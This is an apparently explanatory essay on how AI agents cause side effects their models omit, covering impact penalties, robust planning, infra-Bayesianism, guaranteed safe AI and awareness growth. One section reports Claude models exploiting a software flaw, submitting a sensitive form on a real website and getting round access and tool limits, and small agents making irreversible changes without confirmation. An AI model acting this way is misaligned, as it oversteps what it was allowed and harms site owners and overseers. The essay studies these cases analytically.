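The penalty works only if the damage soon affects something in the model. With γ = 0.97, a loss that begins 100 steps later counts for only 5 per cent as much as an immediate one. The model also has to predict the damage. A model without the water table might learn from other greenhouses that pumps fail in 1 per cent of weeks, and the controller would then incur a small penalty for pumping. But the penalty would be the same whether its borehole was full or nearly dry, so the controller would not pump more cautiously as the water ran out.

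Even when the model predicts the damage, the penalty measures the agent's loss of options rather than other people's losses. If the controller's borehole is deeper than the neighbours' wells, the wells will run dry first, without affecting what the controller can do. The neighbours might get the pump switched off, which would reduce the controller's options, but the penalty would reflect this only if the model predicts it too.

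So the reply holds when the agent itself will soon need the omitted thing and its model has learned the connection. It is weakest for harm to other people that never affects the agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that an agent's distant effects might not show up in its auxiliary values. Saisubramanian and colleagues note more generally that attainable utility and future tasks both depend on the agent's state representation being good enough to calculate the change.

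### Learning from people which changes matter

In a method that Saisubramanian and colleagues developed, the agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects and learns a penalty for them from human feedback. It puts its task first, and a slack value sets how much task performance it may give up to reduce side effects. If the best plan yields 100 kilograms and the slack is 5, the controller considers every plan that yields at least 95 and picks the one with the lowest learned penalty. It will switch to the rain tank if that plan yields 96 kilograms, but not if it yields 94. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harms.

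This method can protect something the model omits, because the agent only has to observe the conditions that cause the damage, not the damage itself. If the neighbours object whenever the borehole pump runs, the controller can learn to avoid running it without any variable for the water table. The first premise of the argument still holds, because the penalty depends on an action the model represents, but that action now stands in for the omitted harm. However, the penalty applies to pumping whether or not it does harm. The controller can't learn that pumping is harmless in a wet spring and harmful in August unless its model distinguishes the two. Feedback may also be biased or late.

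In Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), as Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, the agent is unsure which features in its model people will let it change. It first looks for a way to do its task without changing any of the uncertain features, and goes ahead if it finds one. Otherwise it asks about a few of them, chosen to keep the worst possible regret low, and plans again. In a 2020 extension, the agent works out whether side effects are unavoidable and stops if they are. Stopping is safer than using a learned penalty with slack, but it prevents the agent from doing the task with as little damage as possible. The agent also can't ask about a feature that its model lacks.

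Shah and colleagues (2019) infer preferences from the starting state. If a vase is still intact in a room that people use, they have probably taken care to avoid it, so the agent should too. To infer this, the agent must know how the room would have changed if nobody had cared, and it again needs a variable for the vase.

In a fourth approach, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call environment shaping, a person who knows about the side effect changes the surroundings, rather than the agent's model, so that the agent can't easily cause it. For example, the grower could disconnect the borehole without adding the reason to the controller's model. This works only where people can alter the surroundings.

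### Software agents and the effects of their tools

Language-model agents now act through software tools that send emails, delete files and submit forms. Much of the damage these tools can do is outside the records they change. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, give the example of sending an email. The mailbox only gains a message, so the measured change in the mailbox would be tiny, but nobody can make the recipients unread it.

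Kovalenko and Redchych therefore have each tool declare its effects. A declaration states whether the tool only calculates or reads, makes a change that someone can later correct, or does something irreversible. It also lists the records the tool reads and writes. A program can then replay an agent's actions and check whether the agent asked before every irreversible step and whether it changed anything unrelated to the task. The declarations give the agent a usable description of the effects, although any effect left out of them is still missing.

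In a test of 498 office tasks, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 deletions and other irreversible changes without confirmation, and it changed unrelated records in 10 per cent of tasks. After training on examples of good behaviour, it completed more than 99 per cent of the tasks with no violations. This behaviour carried over poorly to an online shop whose tools the model had never used. In 547 tasks there, the original model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds, while two trained versions made 24 and 37.

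By default, the models could not see the declarations. Giving them this information was not enough to make them act on it. When Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the effects into the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names during training, the number fell only from 24 to 19. They think the models had learned to associate asking with particular tool names.

Stronger models also make errors of this kind. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which leading agents repeated an action in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. If an agent can't tell whether its first payment went through, the payment's status is a latent variable it has to infer, and it could check before paying again.

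### Effects the agent foresaw

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee
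- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal. It also considers the behaviour much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September.

An agent may cause a side effect because it couldn't foresee the effect, or because it foresaw it and acted anyway. An agent usually needs some information about a tool's limit to get around it, so a missing variable probably doesn't explain the workarounds. The form is harder to classify because Claude may not have considered that a real person would read it, or may have considered this and given it too little weight. Outsiders can't tell which happened because Anthropic withholds details of the cases, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the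 sites.

Running the agent again with the effect spelled out can help show why it caused the effect. If it stops, it probably lacked the information. If it continues, as Claude Mythos 5 often did in Anthropic's reruns of the simulation incidents, the problem is the weight it gives the effect.

A penalty can work on an effect the agent foresees, because the effect is already in its model and only needs more weight. If nothing in the model reflects the effect, the agent first needs better information, such as a tool's declaration or a neighbour's complaint, before a penalty can work. Removing access, as in disconnecting the borehole, works in both cases. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects websites whether or not the model foresees the harm, but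 the evaluations can no longer test how a model behaves on the live web.

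## Planning for the worst case over a set of models

A penalty on side effects works only if a model predicts the effects. Designers who can't justify any single model may still know a range that contains the truth. Suppose the greenhouse's designers have never heard of mould, but other growers tell them that the effect of misting on a week's yield ranges from an average gain of 1.5 kilograms to an average loss of 12.5 kilograms. The designers can use this range without knowing its cause.

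### Maximin and minimax regret

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief, a name that Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. "Convex" means that the set includes every weighted average of its members. If C is the set and U the utility, the worst-case value of a policy π is

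V(π) = min E_P[U | π],

where the minimum runs over every distribution P in C. The maximin rule picks the policy with the highest V. Misting has a worst-case value of −12.5 and leaving the air dry has a value of 0, so the controller doesn't mist. The rule needs no probabilities for the members of the set. Uncertainty of this kind, where nobody can justify a probability, is called Knightian. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from axioms about preferences in 1989.

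Another rule, minimax regret, picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The two rules can lead to different choices. In the table, a grower chooses between two tomato varieties and has two models of the season.

| Variety | Yield under model 1 | Yield under model 2 | Lowest yield | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy | 50 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg |
| Delicate | 100 kg | 40 kg | 40 kg | 10 kg |

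Maximin selects the hardy variety and minimax regret selects the delicate one. Minimax regret looks more sensible here, since choosing the hardy variety gives up a possible 50 kilograms to avoid losing 10. But which option it selects can depend on other options that are available but not chosen. Suppose the shop also stocks a third variety that yields 20 kilograms under model 1 and 100 under model 2. The largest regrets are now 50 for the hardy variety, 60 for the delicate one and 80 for the new one, so minimax regret switches to the hardy variety. Maximin selects the hardy variety with or without the third option.

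Maximin can't separate the two varieties if the set includes a hailstorm that destroys every crop, because both then have a lowest yield of zero. The designers can avoid this by giving hail an ordinary probability, say 5 per cent, and keeping only the two season models in the set. The worst-case values are then 47.5 for the hardy variety and 38 for the other, so maximin again favours the hardy variety. Designers therefore have to decide which uncertainties to give a probability and which to represent as separate models in the set.

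### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process applies maximin to decisions over many steps. The model has a set of possible transition probabilities, called an uncertainty set, instead of a single known set, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the formalism to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

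*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this problem is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones. Researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity, meaning that the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. The planner can then work backwards from the end, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, and find the worst probabilities for each state separately.

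This assumption can be badly wrong when one omitted variable affects many states. Suppose each week is wet with the same unknown probability θ, between 0.2 and 0.8. A plan earns £100 if the first week is wet, which suits the seedlings, and another £100 if the second week is dry, which suits the harvest. Its expected value is 100θ + 100(1 − θ) = £100 whatever θ is. Rectangularity lets θ differ between weeks, so the worst case combines θ = 0.2 in the first week with θ = 0.8 in the second, which gives only £40. A controller would therefore choose another plan that guaranteed £60, and earn £40 less on average.

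The rectangular set errs on the side of caution, because it includes every combination that could really occur. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describe this as the usual trade-off, since rectangularity makes problems tractable but the resulting policies conservative. Some alternatives link the states. In the experiments of *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), a linked set gave less conservative worst-case estimates than one that treated each state separately. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) allows links among only some of the states.

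A stronger form of rectangularity also treats each action in a state separately, which affects whether the agent can gain by choosing actions at random. Suppose exactly one of two pumps will fail, and nobody knows which. Relying on either pump has a worst-case success rate of 0, but choosing by coin toss succeeds half the time whichever pump fails. If the set of models treats the pumps separately, its worst case has both failing, and the coin toss doesn't help. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) gives the general result that randomising can improve the worst case under the weaker assumption but never under the stronger one.

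### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The planner in a robust Markov decision process usually knows the uncertainty set in advance. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is about agents that have to learn it. Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set instead of a single distribution. A hypothesis that specifies only part of the environment can be exactly true and still small enough to store. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that predicts its own movements with ordinary probabilities but describes the people around it only by a set of possible behaviours.

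In the earlier frost example, a Bayesian controller that predicted humidity well but underestimated the chance of frost left the heating off, which cost £10 a night on average, compared with £5 for heating. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give frost its true probability of 1 per cent and leave the probabilities of humidity readings unspecified, so no humidity reading can count against it. Under this hypothesis, heating has the lowest worst-case expected cost.

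Updating a credal set is harder than updating a single distribution. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution and then taking the worst case, can make an agent abandon its own plan. For example, a controller with two models of foggy weeks might plan in advance whether to mist if it sees fog, then choose differently after seeing it.

| | Probability of fog | Yield in fog if it mists | Yield in fog if it doesn't | Yield without fog |
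|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 60 kg | 40 kg | 80 kg |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0 kg | 30 kg | 80 kg |

Before the week begins, a plan to mist in fog is worth 70 kilograms under model 1 and 72 under model 2. A plan not to mist is worth 60 and 75. Maximin therefore favours misting, by 70 to 60. If the controller considers only foggy weeks once fog arrives, misting has a worst case of 0 and not misting has a worst case of 30, so it switches to not misting. This gives model 2 full weight, although fog was five times as likely under model 1.

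Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by storing each distribution as a pair, (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. The pair gives a utility function f the value λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent takes the lowest value over all its pairs. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

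(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)),

where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the utility of a whole history. The first part shrinks in proportion to how improbable the observation was. The second part adds the value the agent would have received if it had observed something else.

After the fog, model 1 has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5 × 80 = 40, while model 2 has a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 72. Misting is worth 0.5 × 60 + 40 = 70 under model 1 and 72 under model 2. Not misting is worth 60 and 75, respectively. These values are the same as before the week began, so the controller keeps to its plan. A last step rescales all the pairs equally, which doesn't affect the ranking. With only one pair, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

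The offsets are in kilograms of tomatoes, so how this controller updates depends on its goal, unlike Bayesian probabilities, which don't depend on what the agent wants. If the goal omits groundwater, the offsets omit it too.

### What the regret theorems guarantee

Kosoy introduced the learning problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). A bandit is a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a result each time. On every round, an adversary may choose any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and may take the whole history into account. Let V* be the best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis. After T rounds, the agent's regret is

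T · V* − (its expected total reward).

Appel and Kosoy prove bounds for many problems of this type. For a robust Markov decision process with S states and A actions, played in T episodes of H steps, they give an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about four times as many episodes. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

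Kosoy and Pathak found a case that a computer can solve in polynomial time with regret of about √T, and no learner can do better than √T in that case. Their hypotheses are linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, the water the plants take up and the water that drains away must add up to the water supplied, but the equation doesn't specify the split. The learner maintains a region of plausible outcomes and picks the arm with the best worst case, using a penalty to discount outcomes far outside the region. If the average result from that arm is too far from the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so there are about log T enlargements, and each adds about √T to the regret.

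Small changes to the problem, such as letting the outcomes be shares that add up to 1, make it NP-hard. In most of these variants, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis.

In the frost example, such a theorem would guarantee a long-run average loss of about £5 a night, compared with the Bayesian controller's £10, provided the agent's class included the partial hypothesis about frost. But V* is a modest standard. If misting were safe in this greenhouse, and the growers' range were the only true hypothesis in the class, an agent that never misted would have no regret relative to V*. Appel and Kosoy chose this standard because in some robust Markov decision processes the regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length.

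The theorems are also about long-run averages. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is optimistic about arms it hasn't tried, so it may have to try a bad arm to learn that it is bad. A hypothesis counts as true only if it holds after every possible history. If one mistake could permanently dry up the borehole, every true hypothesis has to allow for a dry borehole, so the value it guarantees is low.

### The trap bandit

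Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems of this kind. In their trap bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a 1,000-point loss on each pull. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had the same beliefs about which arm gave rewards more often, but it put the safe and risky worlds in a set and planned for the worse of them.

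| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Its prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

A greedy agent always takes the action that currently looks best. A Bayesian agent that explored more, using Thompson sampling, did almost as badly with the wrong prior and had a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

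With the right prior, the Bayesian agent matched the infra-Bayesian one exactly, so the whole difference between them comes from the wrong prior. The prior had to be very wrong to produce that difference. The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trap goes off on 1 per cent of pulls. Always pulling the higher-reward arm would then gain 40 in a safe world and lose 960 in a risky one, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of a risky world is below 4 per cent. Designers who suspected a trap strongly enough to include a risky world in the set could also have given that world a probability of 10 per cent, and a Bayesian agent would then have had reason to avoid the arm. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up nearly all of the 40 it could have gained.

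Both agents had the true world among their hypotheses, so the experiment is evidence about bad priors and doesn't test what happens when the agent's hypotheses omit the trap.

A second experiment had two arms whose chances of giving a reward could change at every step, the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm kept giving more reward, because an adversary could be making that arm look attractive. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would make the same choice. Their agent handles only small problems, and its regret grows in proportion to time, so the experiments don't demonstrate the √T guarantee.

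### When the set excludes the truth

A credal set is itself a model, and the true probabilities may lie outside it. Suppose the designers allow the probability of frost to be anything from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. The worst-case average loss without heating is then £4 a night, less than the £5 cost of heating, so the controller leaves the heating off. If the true probability is 1 per cent, the average loss is £10 a night, which is more than the worst case the controller planned for.

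The usual reply is that a set is much easier to get right than a single model. Appel and Kosoy say only that realizability becomes "much weaker and more realistic", and their theorems still require a true hypothesis in the class. The designers also don't need an exact upper limit on the probability of frost. Heating is worthwhile whenever that probability exceeds 0.5 per cent, so limits of 0.6 and 5 per cent lead to the same decision. They could widen the range further to be safe, but a controller that allowed for any probability of frost at all would run the heating in July.

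This reply works well when people know which quantity is uncertain and roughly how far it can vary. It is weaker when they take the range from experience elsewhere, as with the growers' figures for misting, because this greenhouse may be damper than any of theirs. It doesn't help with possibilities that nobody can describe.

### When the objective omits something

A more basic objection is that the objective determines which outcome counts as worst, so a flawed objective can pick the wrong one. In both sets of regret theorems, the agent knows its reward function and can calculate each reward from its actions and observations. A greenhouse controller rewarded for kilograms of tomatoes would treat the lowest yield as the worst case.

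Planning for the worst case can make the harm worse. Suppose watering from the rain tank yields 100 kilograms in a wet season and 60 in a dry one, while the borehole yields 90 in either. If 90 per cent of seasons are wet, the tank yields 96 kilograms on average, and a controller that maximised expected yield would use it. A maximin controller would use the borehole, because the borehole's worst case is 90 kilograms and the tank's is 60. The borehole is reliable because it draws on the neighbours' groundwater, which the objective omits.

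Designers can respond by making the objective uncertain too. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* includes reward functions as well as transitions in its uncertainty set, and the monograph *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also covers uncertain rewards. Inverse reward design applied the same idea to a robot that planned for the worst plausible weight on lava. If the set includes a reward function with a large enough penalty for running the borehole pump, the maximin controller will go back to the tank.

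The designers still have to put that function in the set. If they included every possible reward function, every policy would have the same terrible worst case, because some functions penalise watering, some penalise heating and some penalise doing nothing. So they have to narrow the set, and if they have never thought of the wells, they have no reason to keep the functions that penalise harming them.

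### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims to prove that an AI system is safe, which goes further than choosing a cautious policy. The approach combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

The world model can include Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for all of them. In the greenhouse, the proof might have to hold however often the grower leaves the door open. They also rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The lowest ranks have no explicit model or only a black-box simulator.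 Above these are causal models that experts have checked, then models that provably follow from the laws of physics. At the top, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary.

A system can satisfy a specification completely, unlike the objectives in the theorems on subset proxies. Once the greenhouse stays below 35 degrees, the controller gains nothing by cooling it further, so the specification itself creates no pressure towards extremes. But the definition only requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. If the specification covers only temperature and crop safety, the water table isn't relevant, and the controller could have a valid proof of safety and still empty the neighbours' wells.

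Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply first that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. ε is hard to estimate because a cause that nobody has thought of would make any figure for it too low.

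They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because the system needs a model that is accurate only for the plan it chooses, while a proof needs one that covers everything the system might do, in a form people can trust. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them true. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells.

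*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its priorities but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

The largest test of the idea is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British public research funder. Dalrymple led the programme at first, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely and turns to making society more resilient.

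AI progress also led ARIA to change part of its plan. It had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled that part and moved the money into the tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

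Software is a good place to start because a program's instructions are already formal, so a model of them can leave out much less than a model of a greenhouse. Some evidence suggests that such proofs hold up in practice. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. If the tools mature, Ammann hopes to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices, where the models would have to cover physical processes and the people who depend on them.

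## Acting when the agent cannot say what is missing

Planning for the worst case over a set of models doesn't help if every model in the set omits mould. The controller might still have good reason to suspect that its models are incomplete, even though it can't identify what they omit.

The controller is uncertain in the ordinary sense about whether next week will be wet or dry, because it can give each possibility a probability. It is unaware of mould, which isn't among the possibilities it considers. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could take that possibility into account in the present decision without further evidence or reflection. Under this definition, early industrialists were unaware that their factories could warm the planet, and someone who knows a fact but doesn't think of it in time is also unaware of it.

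An agent's awareness can grow by expansion or by refinement. Suppose a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only whether the rent will rise. Realising that the landlord might sell is an expansion, because it adds a possibility that excludes all the earlier ones. Realising that interest rates matter is a refinement, because it splits the earlier possibilities into cases with different interest rates.

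### Whether "something else" can have a probability

An obvious response is to add "something else" to the list, an entry philosophers call a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all that covers everything else, because it would need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those it can't express. They accept a more modest version that stands for whatever the agent thinks it may have left out. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism against the objection to catch-alls and argues that becoming more aware always consists in drawing finer distinctions. For a designer, the more pressing question is whether the entry can be given useful numbers.

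Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which nobody has tried on the scale required. A policymaker might think the plan is better than doing nothing in every situation she can list, but reject it because of the ones she can't. Similarly, suppose a new growth hormone would add 10 kilograms to the crop in every situation the controller's model covers. If "something else", meaning any situation outside the model, has probability p and would be as bad as losing 300 kilograms, the expected gain is 10(1 − p) − 300p, which is negative when p is above about 3.2 per cent.

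An agent can estimate p roughly from experience. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that an agent should expect surprises in situations that are new or unusually complex, and that it can use its past surprises to help recognise such situations. If one in twenty new treatments at similar greenhouses had an effect nobody had listed, 5 per cent would be a reasonable estimate of p. The size of the loss is harder to estimate because the records include only surprises that growers noticed and survived.

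Karni and Vierø (2016) give conditions under which an agent's choices reveal both a probability of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for them, even if those consequences are unimaginable or don't exist. These numbers can therefore be meaningful, but the result doesn't help designers who have yet to choose them.

The catch-all also has no effect on the choice unless it counts against some actions more than others. If the controller attached the same probability and loss to using the hormone and to using plain water, the catch-all would cancel out. The controller therefore has to judge which action is less familiar, and it can do this only if its model records what makes the action new.

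An agent that expects to make discoveries also has a reason to avoid committing to a plan too early. *Open-minded updatelessness* points out that the earlier an agent commits, the less time it has to think of considerations that would have changed the plan. It warns that advanced AI systems could make bad commitments because their starting beliefs lack important hypotheses. Such systems would be in a worse position than the controller that kept to its plan when fog arrived, because that controller knew about fog when it made the plan.

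### Reverse Bayesianism

Suppose an engineer adds mould to the controller's model. Bayes' rule doesn't give the new probabilities, because it only moves probability between possibilities that already had some. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the discovery should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If P is the probability before the discovery and P₊ the probability after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

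P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates the rule with an example from Richard Bradley. A forecaster gives cold, rainy weather a probability of 0.4 and cold, snowy weather 0.1, and divides the remaining 0.5 among other kinds of weather. She then realises that it might be misty instead. If she gives mist a probability of 0.2, every old probability shrinks by a fifth. Cold rain falls to 0.32 and cold snow to 0.08, so the ratio is still 4 to 1. If she instead realises that the weather could be humid or not, cold rain keeps its probability of 0.4, which she divides between humid and non-humid cold rain.

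Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Suppose one bet is worth 1 unit of utility if the weather is cold and rainy, and another is worth 4 units if it is cold and snowy. Each has an expected value of 0.4, so the forecaster is indifferent between them. Karni and Vierø assume that discovering new states doesn't change a preference between two options that have the same result in all of those states. Both bets are worth nothing if it is misty, so she must still be indifferent after discovering mist, and cold rain must still be four times as likely as cold snow.

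In their theory, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence adds five states, making nine. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four states in two, making eight. In both cases, the probabilities of the original states keep the same ratios to one another, with a split state's probability counted as the sum of its two parts.

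Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't explain where an agent's starting probabilities come from either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the controller still needs the probability to decide whether to mist. On the earlier figures, misting gains 5 kilograms without mould and loses 30 with it, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of mould is below 1/7. Reverse Bayesianism allows the controller to set that probability at 1 per cent, which would justify misting, or at 40 per cent, which would not.

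### Counterexamples and replies

Mahtani's objection uses two cases with the same structure. In one, a guest in a flat hears singing in the shower and thinks it must be the landlord or the tenant, Bob. It then occurs to the guest that the flat might have another tenant. In the other, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes the tails side always shows a lion. They then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

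| Case | Probabilities before | Ratio that should stay the same | Probability that should change relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord to Bob | A tenant is singing (rises) |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads to tails | The coin shows a lion (falls) |

Reverse Bayesianism gives the new possibility a probability of zero if it is applied to every pair of possibilities. The guest had thought "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" equally likely, so they would have to stay equally likely, which leaves no probability for a second tenant. Applying the rule only to possibilities that exclude each other doesn't help, because the landlord would still have to be exactly as likely as Bob and as a tenant, so Bob and a tenant would again have to be equally likely.

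Because the starting probabilities are the same in both cases, no rule that uses only those probabilities can give the right answer in both. Mahtani suggests that people have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't consciously considering. A first-time guest in what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. These attitudes then guide the new probabilities.

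This is a plausible account of people, and perhaps of language models, since both know many things they don't apply to every task. It doesn't help a controller that has never represented mould in any form. Mahtani doesn't try to extend the account to radically new concepts.

Steele and Stefánsson give cases in which the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Suppose you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two of them are having an affair. Another friend then suggests they might be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, although you had already considered both.

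One reply is that the discovery changes the meaning of the old possibilities, so the rule no longer applies to them. Steele and Stefánsson object that this is ad hoc and removes most of the rule's interest. Another reply is that the agent first adds the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, then changes those ratios in a separate learning step. Steele and Stefánsson consider the second step unmotivated because the agent has received no new evidence.

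Something like the second step seems natural, however, for a machine that stores its data. After adding mould to its model, the controller can recalculate how well each explanation fits its records. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a rule that combines an extension of reverse Bayesianism with ordinary updating. Roussos's *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024) also separates two stages, in which the agent first revises what it is aware of and then extends its beliefs. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

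Other researchers give up the fixed ratios. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, propose a rule under which a discovery can make an agent more uncertain, because it isn't sure how to interpret the new terms, or less uncertain, because it has learned something about its own unawareness. Pettigrew finds that the standard arguments for Bayes' rule, which all support the same response to new evidence, support different responses to new possibilities.

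Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule of this kind holds. The old ratio stays the same when the discovery has no bearing on the comparison, and someone has to judge whether it does. For example, learning about mould shouldn't change the relative chances of a wet week and a dry one, but it should change the relative chances that too much water or too little light ruined a bed, because mould grows where it is damp.

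### Actions the agent has not discovered

An agent can also be unaware of some of its own options. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, add an "explore" action to a Markov decision process. Exploring may reveal a new action, but the agent doesn't know in advance what that action will be. Let D(t) be the probability that the t-th attempt reveals a new action when one remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed.

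In their main example, the agent has one action, which earns r₁ per step, and knows that exactly one other exists, which earns a larger amount r₂. Suppose D(t) = 1/(t + 1)². The probability that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which is always above 1/2. The agent can search forever and still have no more than an even chance of success, so its expected reward can't exceed the midpoint between r₁ and r₂.

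In general, whether the agent can learn to behave near-optimally depends on the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … . If every term is below 1 and the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to behave near-optimally, but how long this takes depends on how quickly the sum grows.

| Chance of success on attempt t | Growth of the sum | To halve the chance of total failure |
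|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | Steady | About 69 more attempts |
| 1/(t + 1) | Like log t | About twice as many attempts |
| 1/((t + 1) ln(t + 1)) | Like log(log t) | About the square of the number of attempts |
| 1/(t + 1)² | Never exceeds 1 | Impossible once the chance is near 1/2 |

Learning takes polynomial time in the first two rows and exponential time in the third. The first row describes random search through a known, finite set of possible actions, such as the settings of a helicopter's controls. The chance may fall in a search for a mathematical proof, because each failure makes a proof seem less likely to exist.

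Halpern and colleagues' algorithm can run without being given the number of states or actions, but it needs D, so designers must know how quickly the agent will discover things nobody has described. In the model, exploring also leaves the state unchanged, but a controller that tries random combinations of heaters and pumps could kill the plants. "Near-optimal" refers to the agent's own reward. If that reward ignores groundwater, the valuable new action could be running the borehole pump.

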